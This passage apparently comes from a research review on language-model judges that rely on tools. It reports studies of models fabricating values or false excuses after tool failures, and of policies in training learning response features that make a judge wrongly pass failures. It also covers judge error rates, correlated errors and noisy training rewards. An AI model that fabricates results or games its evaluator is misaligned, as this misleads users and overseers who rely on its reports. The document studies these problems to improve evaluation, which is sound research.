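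A tool can also return nothing usable, leaving the model to interpret the missing result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and set up the tool never to return them. In 14.1 percent of 688 cases, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not giving one. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45.3 percent of cases when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

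Some of these assertions treated missing data as zero or "none". A judge could do the same by concluding from an empty test log that no test had failed.

Sethi and colleagues cut the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent by requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. This may be an easy remedy for judges too. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the model would write "FAILED" after a usable one.

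Checking again helps only if the new check returns better evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis agents received but left the underlying tables intact. In one example, the tool returned the correct highest revenue with the wrong store's name. In a controlled test on 24 questions, agents that had started from a false result got another chance. With clean evidence, they were right in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier work. When the new evidence contained the same error, they were never right.

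In a larger experiment, later checks could also return false results. Agents checked and still gave the false answer in 101 cases, and in 78 of those, every relevant check had returned altered evidence. A judge whose script had lost a stanza of the poem would face the same problem, because rerunning the script would print 321 again. The judge would have to go back to the original poem to catch the error.

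### From agents to judges

Yang, Kraishan, Sethi, Tao and their colleagues all studied agents that answer questions or carry out tasks. Their main finding probably also applies to judges, because a judge receives tool results in the same way. Themis, the judge that Li and colleagues trained, followed an altered weather report just as these agents followed altered search results.

The exact rates are less likely to carry over, because a wrong value changes a pass-or-fail verdict only if it crosses the pass mark. The 321-word poem gets the same verdict if the tool counts 300 or 340 words, and the tool would have to overstate the length by about 9 percent for the poem to pass. An agent asked for the exact count would be wrong in all these cases.

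A judge can also compare the tool's result with the response. If they disagree, the judge has a reason to look more closely. This doesn't help when the tool and the response are wrong in the same way, for example when a program contains a bug that the tests don't cover.

Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong results more often for facts that change quickly and for papers published after the models' training. Judges often assess new work, so the study's averages may understate how often a judge would believe a wrong result.

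### False assurances and false alarms

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) comes closer to the judge's situation because its models return verdicts. They read C or C++ functions and decide whether each is vulnerable to attack or safe. The functions come in 916 pairs, each with a vulnerable version and one that programmers had fixed. The study tested eleven model configurations, though not every configuration saw every pair.

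The tool is a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, its notes list the safety checks that protect the operation and any that seem to be missing. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied the notes in six ways:

| Notes the model sees | Versions of the function |
|---|---|
| None | Both |
| All the analyser's notes, all true | Both |
| Only true notes about the code that the fix affects | Both |
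| Only true notes about other parts of the code | Both |
| False assurance that a missing check exists | Vulnerable |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing | Fixed |

A model could refute every false note by reading the function. For example, according to one note, line 12 checks an index, but that line only returns −1.

The full set of true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance. The effect of false notes depended on their direction. With true notes about the relevant operations, deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the vulnerabilities, but it found only 64 percent when false assurances replaced those notes. On the fixed versions, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67 to 79 percent. The alarm led the model to look for the check, and finding it made the model more confident that the code was safe.

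Accuracy alone can hide how much a model trusts the notes, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can't be pushed much further by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

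$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

The difference, $\Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$, is zero if a model follows false assurances and false alarms equally. The measure was developed on four configurations, and the prediction was written down before seven new models were tested. The average difference for the new models was 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly lowered detection of vulnerabilities in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

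These models correctly overrule the tool in some cases, mainly when it wrongly reports a problem. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances that there was no problem. A likely reason is that the model can check for a reported problem but has less reason to keep looking when the tool reports none. For a judge that reads test results, the equivalent danger is a test suite that wrongly reports a pass.

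The reviewers' notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment had almost the reverse effect, and false claims of failure usually did more damage. This may be because the analyser's claims are easier to verify. Its alarm names an operation a few lines away, where the model can find the supposedly missing check, while the reviewer's note only said that the whole attempt had failed.

### Checking each claim separately

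Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat to check the notes one claim at a time in a separate call, without asking for a verdict on the function. The model refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. It could therefore recognize most false assurances, but often didn't check them during an ordinary audit. Some of the gap may still arise because it is harder to establish that a check is missing, which refutes an assurance, than to find one that exists, which refutes an alarm.

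The separate check wrongly refuted only 2 percent of the true assurances but 45 percent of the true concerns. By the earlier inequality, applied to single claims, acting on the check's refutations would help for assurances if more than about 3 percent of them were false, and for concerns if more than about 36 percent were. Some analysers may well be that unreliable, since false alarms are a main reason developers give for not using these tools.

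The final remedy gives the model the confirmed notes in its audit and, separately, the claims that the check refuted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, which is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.002$), and didn't change its accuracy with true notes. For a second model, qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78 to 84 percent ($p = 0.13$), and the share of vulnerabilities it found with true notes fell by 5 points. Both of these changes could be chance. The remedy doubles the number of calls.

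Showing the model the refuted claims seems to help more than removing them. In an earlier comparison, accuracy rose by 13 points when the model saw the claims and by 6 when the researchers removed them.

Changing the instructions was less dependable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent on the functions the researchers had used to choose this wording. On new functions, accuracy rose from 38 to 45 percent, which could be chance. This is a reason to be cautious about other prompt remedies, including the warning line that Brown and colleagues tried, until someone tests them on new data.

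The study covers only single functions, with notes that the researchers altered. Errors from real analysers may be harder to refute, in which case models would probably accept them more often.

### The case for giving the judge the last word

Some developers deliberately let the judge overrule the tool. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated applications, such as online shops, for training agents. Language models wrote the applications, and most of the 100 sampled contained bugs. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the agent's work. GPT-5 then reads the program's findings and the record of the agent's actions, and makes the final decision.

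The argument for this design is that a fault in the environment can make a correct program give the wrong result. If a call times out or an update is only partly saved, the database may lack the change that the program checks for, even though the agent made the right request. The judge can detect the failed call in the record and return "environment error" instead of "completed", "partially completed" or "agent error". However, the published formula gives the agent a reward of 0 for an environment error, the same as for an agent error. The judge can raise the reward above 0 only by returning "partially completed" or "completed".

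Wang and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of verdict and tested them on tool calling. Agents with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 when trained on the program's verdicts, 55.5 when trained on verdicts from a judge without the program's findings, and 65.9 when the judge had those findings. The combination also scored highest on this test at the two other model sizes. This supports using both sources of evidence, but it doesn't show how often the judge overruled the program or how often it was right to do so. The program alone gave no partial credit, which may explain part of the difference.

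Giving the judge the final decision makes the score less stable. When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, its verdict changed between runs on 9.2 percent of them. The figure was 18.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7 percent for Qwen3.5. Environment errors occurred in about 4 percent of training attempts, so even the most stable of these judges was inconsistent more often than the environment failed.

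*OpenComputer* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared a checking program and a language-model judge with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The program agreed with people on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. If the judge had overruled the program whenever they disagreed, it would have corrected at most the program's 7 errors and introduced at least 18 new ones. The judge never saw the program's findings, and might have done better with them.

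A judge has much better grounds for overruling a tool when it has evidence that the tool lacked. In Agent World Model, the judge could see failed calls that the database didn't record. In OpenComputer, the program read the exact state of the application, while the judge worked from screenshots, in which two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look much like values in neighbouring cells.

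## How do tool error and judge error combine?

The combined error is easiest to calculate for a judge that sees only a tool's "pass" or "fail", not the response itself, and misreads that result at random. Few real judges are this restricted, but the case shows how much misreading alone can reduce accuracy.

### A judge that sees only "pass" or "fail"

Suppose a tool passes 98 percent of good responses and 1 percent of bad ones. The judge should copy the result into its verdict, but it turns 5 percent of passes into fails and 5 percent of fails into passes. A good response can then pass in two ways. Either the tool passes it and the judge reads the result correctly, or the tool wrongly fails it and the judge misreads the fail. The same two routes exist for a bad response:

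$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) = 0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.059$$

A confusion matrix collects such rates in a table. In the tool's matrix, the first row is for good responses and the second for bad ones, and the columns give the shares that pass and fail. The judge's matrix has a row for each tool result. Multiplying the two gives the matrix for the final verdicts:

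$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.932 & 0.068 \\ 0.059 & 0.941 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the same multiplication in a proof about mislabelled training data.

The *Youden index* reduces a confusion matrix to one number: 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. A perfect check has an index of 1, and a check that passes good and bad responses equally often has an index of 0. (Statisticians write the index as $J$, which is unrelated to the $J$ that stood for the judge earlier.) Gupta and Joshi note that the index is the determinant of the matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the indices multiply too:

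$$J_{\text{score}} = J_{\text{tool}} \times J_{\text{judge}} = 0.97 \times 0.90 = 0.873$$

A drop from 0.97 to 0.873 can be serious when good responses are rare. Suppose 100 responses out of 1,000 are good. The tool passes 98 good responses and 9 bad ones, so about 92 percent of its passes are correct. After the judge misreads some of the tool's results, about 93 good responses and 53 bad ones pass, and only 64 percent of passes are correct. Nearly all the extra false passes come from the 891 bad responses that the tool had correctly failed. Even a judge that errs only 1 percent of the time in each direction, near the low end of the published misreading rates, lowers the share of correct passes to 84 percent.

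If the tool is instead a proof checker that never passes a bad proof, the judge still turns 5 percent of the checker's fails into passes, so 5 percent of bad proofs get through. Improving the tool further can't help, because the judge makes these errors after the tool has given the right answer.

The Youden index does not show which kind of error a judge makes. A lenient judge that reads every pass correctly but turns 10 percent of fails into passes has an index of 0.90, and so does a strict judge that reads every fail correctly but turns 10 percent of passes into fails. With the original tool, the combined index is 0.873 for both. Out of the same 1,000 responses, the lenient judge passes 98 good and 98 bad ones, while the strict judge passes 88 good and 8 bad ones. Half of the responses the lenient judge passes are good, compared with 92 percent for the strict judge.

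A combined index also doesn't show whether the errors came from the tool or the judge. A tool at 0.90 with a judge at 0.97 would also give 0.873. To separate tool error from judge error, a developer has to record the tool's results and compare them with both the true labels and the judge's verdicts.

### A limit on what the judge can add

The judge in this example can't know more about the response than the tool's result reveals. Information theory makes this precise in the *data-processing inequality*, which Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, applies to circuits with unreliable parts. Let $Q$ be the response's true quality, $T$ the tool's result and $S$ the score. If $S$ depends on $Q$ only through $T$, then

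$$I(Q;S) \le I(Q;T)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. When 10 percent of responses are good, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a given response is good. The tool's result removes 0.40 bits, and the judge's verdict removes 0.27. Better instructions or a stronger model could raise the judge's figure to at most 0.40.

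Sun also explains a stronger version, which Evans and Schulman proved. If a judge turns fails into passes at rate $a$ and passes into fails at rate $b$, the share of the information that survives is at most

$$1 - \left(\sqrt{b(1-a)} + \sqrt{a(1-b)}\right)^2$$

With error rates of 5 percent in each direction, the maximum is 81 percent. The judge in the example keeps 68 percent. The maximum falls to zero when $a + b = 1$, where the judge's Youden index is zero and its verdict no longer depends on the tool's result.

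There is no useful minimum on how much of a tool's information survives the judge. Sun shows that if the judge makes any errors at all, some signals lose nearly all their information. Sun's example is a tool that almost always returns the same result. If 1 proof out of 1,000 is valid and the checker is perfect, a judge that misreads 5 percent of passes and 5 percent of failures will probably accept the valid proof, along with about 50 invalid ones.

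These limits no longer hold if the judge also sees the response, because information can then reach the verdict without going through the tool. The verdict can now draw on at most the information in the response and the tool's result together. A judge that reads the eucalyptus poem can notice that the script lost a stanza, which nobody could learn from the number 321. But the judge may not make good use of the extra information, and it is also exposed to any flattery in the response.

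The inequality also doesn't depend on how hard something is to compute. A word count depends only on the poem, so in this strict sense the script's output adds no information for a judge that already has the poem. The output still helps, because the judge can't count 321 words reliably. A database query or web search, by contrast, can supply facts that aren't in the response.

### When should the judge win a disagreement?

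Suppose a judge sees the response and forms its own opinion, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. The tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Out of 1,000 responses:

| | Calculation | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong, judge right | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 | 16 |
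| Tool right, judge wrong | 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.20 | 196 |

The judge is right in 16 of the 212 disagreements, or about 7.5 percent. If the judge's verdict were always used when the two disagree, accuracy would fall from 98 to 80 percent. In OpenComputer, the program was wrong on 7 of 120 tasks and the judge on 25. If those errors were independent, the judge would be right in about 19 percent of disagreements.

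Whether the judge's errors are independent of the tool's matters less here than one might expect, because the tool's error rate is so low. Even if the judge were right about all 20 of the tool's errors, it would still be wrong about 200 other responses, so it would be right in only 20 of 220 disagreements, or 9 percent.

The judge therefore shouldn't overrule the tool just because it disagrees, but only when it sees a sign that separates the 16 cases from the 196. The second group is about 12 times as large, so overruling raises accuracy only if the sign is more than about 12 times as common in the first. If the sign appears in half of the 16 cases and 1 percent of the 196, overruling corrects 8 verdicts and makes 2 correct ones wrong, and accuracy rises from 98.0 to 98.6 percent. If it appears in 5 percent of the 196 instead, overruling makes about 10 correct verdicts wrong, and accuracy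 falls.

The most useful signs of tool error are problems with the tool itself, such as a timeout in the log, empty output, a stanza lost by the script, or a list of office items that leaves out headphones. Each makes it more likely that the tool is wrong in that particular case, whatever the judge thinks of the response.

The judge's confidence in its own opinion can also indicate when to overrule the tool, but only if that confidence is very reliable. When the tool's and judge's errors are independent, the judge has to be right more than 98 percent of the time in the cases where its confidence is high enough to overrule the tool. A model may well be that accurate about who Mowgli's main enemy is, but it is unlikely to be that accurate about the length of a poem.

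### Shared blind spots

Correlation between the errors matters more when the tool and the judge agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 788 of the 1,000 responses and are both wrong on 4 of those. The error rate among agreed verdicts is then 0.5 percent, about a quarter of the tool's own error rate.

If the judge is wrong wherever the tool is wrong, they agree on 820 responses and are both wrong on 20. That makes 2.4 percent of the agreed verdicts wrong, compared with 2 percent of all the tool's verdicts. Someone who took agreement as confirmation would trust the agreed verdicts more, even though they are wrong slightly more often.

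The tool and the judge are likely to share an error when the judge writes the tool call. If the judge misinterprets "move all files with duplicate content", it can write a script that checks the wrong condition. Even if it then reads the output correctly, the output can seem to confirm its mistake. An agent and its judge can also share an error by relying on the same outdated web page.

No experiment here measures the correlation between a tool's errors and a judge's, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it between judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth about

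$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. However many judges a developer adds at that correlation, the total can't exceed about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent in a simulation with independent errors. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

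Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, and models that all choose a reasonable minority reading are all marked wrong. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8 percent of the gap in the main analysis. The nine judges were also worth about as little on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

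Fixed programs have correlated errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question. By Kohli's formula, eight such answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones for finding out how often the checker fails. (The audit's figure may partly reflect how hard each question was.)

A second reader also adds little if nobody acts on what the record shows. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors, but they did not test one. A sample of failed runs also leaves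 out any errors that agents caught in time.

### Errors in opposite directions

Two checks can also have nearly opposite weaknesses. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with a small language-model judge on 400 maths responses. The checker rejects some correct answers written in unusual forms, while the judge gives credit for unfinished work. Whenever they disagreed, the checker had rejected the response and the judge had accepted it.

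No simple rule for combining the checker's and judge's verdicts can balance their errors here. Requiring both to accept gives exactly the checker's verdicts, and requiring only one to accept gives exactly the judge's. The combination can improve on both only if something else, such as a person or a stronger model, examines the disagreements.

Opposite errors can cancel in an average. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The figures imply about 200 items, so roughly 12 percent of the individual verdicts were wrong. The small shift may be acceptable to someone who needs only the overall rate, but all 24 errors remain when the verdicts are used individually.

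A judge's misreading can correct a tool's error in a single case. In the opening example, this happens to 1 good response in 1,000, which the tool wrongly fails and the judge then misreads as a pass.

### Chains and checklists

An agentic judge usually reads several outputs before giving a verdict. If it reads each one correctly 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that it reads all ten correctly is

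$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) applies the same formula to judges that work in sequence. If each of three judges is right 85 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 39 percent.

If errors tend to occur together, more chains are free of errors. When each of ten readings has a 98 percent chance of being correct, the probability that all ten are correct lies between 80 percent, if no two errors fall in the same chain, and 98 percent, if all ten readings fail together. Independent errors give about 82 percent, which is close to the worst case. However, correlated errors make agreement much less informative.

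A chain with errors can still end in the right verdict, because a second flip of a "pass" or "fail" undoes the first. If ten readers pass along such a result in turn and each flips it 2 percent of the time, each reader has a Youden index of 0.96 and the whole chain has an index of $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$. The final result matches the original about 83 percent of the time, only slightly more often than all ten readings are correct (about 82 percent).

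In real investigations, the more common problem is that later steps build on an early mistake. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the fault entered a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67 percent of the run. The formula also leaves out errors that come from neither the tool nor the judge. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

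Many judges use a checklist and pass a response only if every item passes, which shifts the balance of errors towards false rejections. The table shows two judges that check each item independently. The even-handed judge errs on 5 percent of items, whether or not they are met. The lenient judge passes 99 percent of the items that are met and 40 percent of those that aren't. The bad response misses exactly one item.

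| Items on the list | Even-handed: good response passes | Even-handed: bad response passes | Lenient: good response passes | Lenient: bad response passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.0% | 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 4.5% | 97% | 39% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% | 90% | 37% |

With ten items, the even-handed judge rejects 40 percent of good responses, although it checks each item with 95 percent accuracy. The false positive rate falls only from 5.0 to 3.2 percent. It would fall much further for responses that fail on several items, because the judge would have to miss every failure to accept them.

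The lenient judge stays lenient however long the list is. The instructions for the chess judge that Hebbar and colleagues tested also made it slow to reject any part of a claim, which may help explain why its acceptances were less reliable than its rejections. In 21 of the 35 rejections in the human study, exactly one part had failed, so the judge would have accepted the whole claim if it had missed that failure.

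Requiring every part to pass also makes scores for whole claims much lower than scores for their parts. When GPT-5.4 wrote commentary with tools, 9.2 percent of the checkable parts were wrong, but only 59.4 percent of its claims counted as correct. Parts that no tool could settle may account for some of the gap.

### Estimating the true pass rate

If the two error rates are known, a developer can work backwards from the share of responses that pass to the share that are good. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good responses, $p$ the share the judge passes, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate. Good responses pass at rate $1-\beta$ and bad ones at rate $\alpha$:

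$$p = \theta\,(1-\beta) + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta} = \frac{p - \alpha}{J}$$

In the opening example, the judge passes 14.6 percent of responses when 10 percent are good. Subtracting the false positive rate of 5.9 percent and dividing by $J = 0.873$ recovers the 10 percent. The formula fails at $J = 0$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, because the judge then passes good and bad responses at the same rate.

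Without the correction, the pass rate is right only by coincidence. For this judge, that happens when about 46 percent of responses are good, and even then 6 percent of the verdicts are wrong. The pass rate is too high when fewer responses are good and too low when more are.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language-model judges. To estimate the error rates, people label a *calibration set* of responses that the judge has also assessed. The share of good responses in this set can differ from the share in the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Several rival methods don't allow for this difference. In simulations with a judge whose false positive rate was 30 percent and false negative rate 10 percent, the usual 95 percent interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained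 the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, however, because dividing by $J$ also magnifies random error. With $n$ test responses and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad calibration responses, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1}\right]$$

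Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the judge then assesses an unlimited number. The estimate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. For a judge that mislabels 35 percent of good responses and 35 percent of bad ones ($J = 0.30$), the margin is 28 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

Sometimes labelling responses directly works better than correcting the judge. If the same people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and ignored the judge, the margin would be 4.2 points, smaller than with the correction. Using those 200 responses as the calibration set would reduce the margin to 3.8 points. A result by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that a judge with equal error rates needs an index of at least 0.71 before the correction can beat direct labelling, even with plenty of labels. None of the seven judges they placed on this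 scale met their condition on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between models' answers.

The corrected estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decides whether items from different reviews of a paper are similar. Its false positive rate was 3.2 percent (3 errors among 94 pairs), so any raw rate below that would give a negative estimate, which the researchers replace with zero. The problem gets worse with fewer labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates for film recommendations was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

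A judge that misses most faults makes the true fault rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that screened automated agents' conversations with customers and caught only about 20 percent of the known fault patterns. If such a judge flags 10 percent of conversations and never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a true fault rate of 50 percent. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of sound conversations, the estimate drops to 33 percent. Neither estimate is reliable, because the 20 percent is the share of fault patterns caught, while the formula requires the share of individual faults caught. If the judge flags nothing, there may be no faults, or the judge may be unable to detect the kind that occurs.

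The most serious limit is the assumption that error rates stay the same. The catalogue judge was wrong on 2.3 percent of film recommendations but 21.8 percent of Amazon products. Both figures may be too low, because the people who labelled the items could see the judge's verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without reference answers, caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. Error rates measured on one model's responses could therefore be badly misleading when applied to another's.

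*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (an index of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the correction with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma's deficit grew to 33.0 points (95 percent interval 19 to 49).

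The correction made an already wrong estimate worse, because it also divides any mistake in the assumed error rates by $J$. Suppose 10 percent of responses are good and the assumed false positive rate is off by 2 points. The estimate is then off by 2 points when $J$ is 0.9 and by 9 points when $J$ is 0.2.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed most of this bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It correctly put Gemma ahead, by an estimated 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still did not contain the true difference.

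## What does training on such scores do?

If a developer only reports a judge's scores, a misread test log makes one verdict wrong and has no further effect. In training, every update makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that scored well, including those the judge passed by mistake. Suppose 1 percent of responses have some feature that always makes the judge misread a fail as a pass. In a report, this feature makes at most 1 percent of the verdicts wrong. But if each round of training doubles the odds that a response has the feature, 91 percent of responses have it after ten rounds.

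An error unconnected to the response can't spread like this, because the policy has nothing to repeat. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if it is independent of the task and the response once the response's true quality is fixed, and *systematic* if it depends on some feature of them. For example, a judge makes random errors if it misreads one log in twenty by chance, and systematic errors if it misreads logs above a certain length.

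### Random errors slow learning by the factor J

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt and discourages the others.

Let $r^*_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is good and 0 if it is bad, and let $r_i$ be the reward the judge gives it. With false positive rate $\alpha$ and false negative rate $\beta$, a good response earns 1 with probability $1-\beta$ and a bad one with probability $\alpha$. Both cases fit into one line:

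$$\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid r^*_i] = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r^*_i = \alpha + J\,r^*_i$$

Here $J$ is the Youden index again. The group's average reward has the expected value $\alpha + J\,\bar r^*$, where $\bar r^*$ is the share of good responses in the group. Subtracting it removes the constant $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(r^*_i - \bar r^*)$$

The judge that misreads 5 percent of a tool's results in each direction had $J = 0.873$. In a group of eight responses, two of them good, perfect rewards would put a good response 0.75 above the average and a bad one 0.25 below it. With this judge, the expected differences are 0.655 and 0.218, so the updates point the same way but are smaller. The tool alone had $J = 0.97$, so the misreading makes training take about 11 percent longer. This slowdown is mild compared with the drop in the share of passes that were correct, which the same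 misreading cut from 92 to 64 percent.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole training run. In its model, bad responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero the policy drifts. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

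The result rests on several assumptions:

- The reward is pass or fail, and the error rates depend only on whether the response is good.
- The policy sometimes produces a good response, since otherwise it has nothing to reinforce.
- The algorithm only subtracts the average. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the gap between good and bad responses becomes $J/\sigma$. In the example, this lowers the factor from 0.87 to about 0.84.
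- Nothing holds the policy back. Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. The policy then settles at a level that depends on $J$, so random errors also lower its final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipping the unit test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

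| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order fits the theory, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they can't show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

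Dividing by $\sigma$ may explain why the two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ. If 87 percent of the responses to a prompt are bad, $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. (The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because a judge that rejects most good responses often rejects the whole group, and the policy then learns nothing from it.) False positives therefore do more damage than false negatives while the policy is still weak.

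### How much random error can training tolerate?

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rewards were reversed on 40 percent of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

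The model's earlier training may explain part of this contrast. The related Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from *random* rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, but possibly its training data included the test questions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds more generally that models tolerate bad rewards best on tasks that already suit them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models trained on mostly wrong answer labels still did well on new problems, while Llama models tended to earn high training rewards but do worse on new problems. One model's tolerance for bad rewards may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

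The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit a whole group of responses or single responses. Reversing every reward for a question only reverses the group's ranking, so the correctly scored groups can outweigh the reversed ones. A judge that misreads one log at a time scrambles the ranking within the group. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared these kinds of error on Python problems, with 10 percent of the test results reversed in each case. Qwen3-8B ended with an average score of 0.883 when the errors hit whole groups, almost the same as with correct rewards (0.884), but 0.863 when they hit single responses and 0.852 when they hit single test results. These last two figures come from only two runs each. Still, misreading mostly happens one response at a time, so the 40 percent result is probably too optimistic for judges.

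### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They built different errors into the checker. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model got right on the first attempt.

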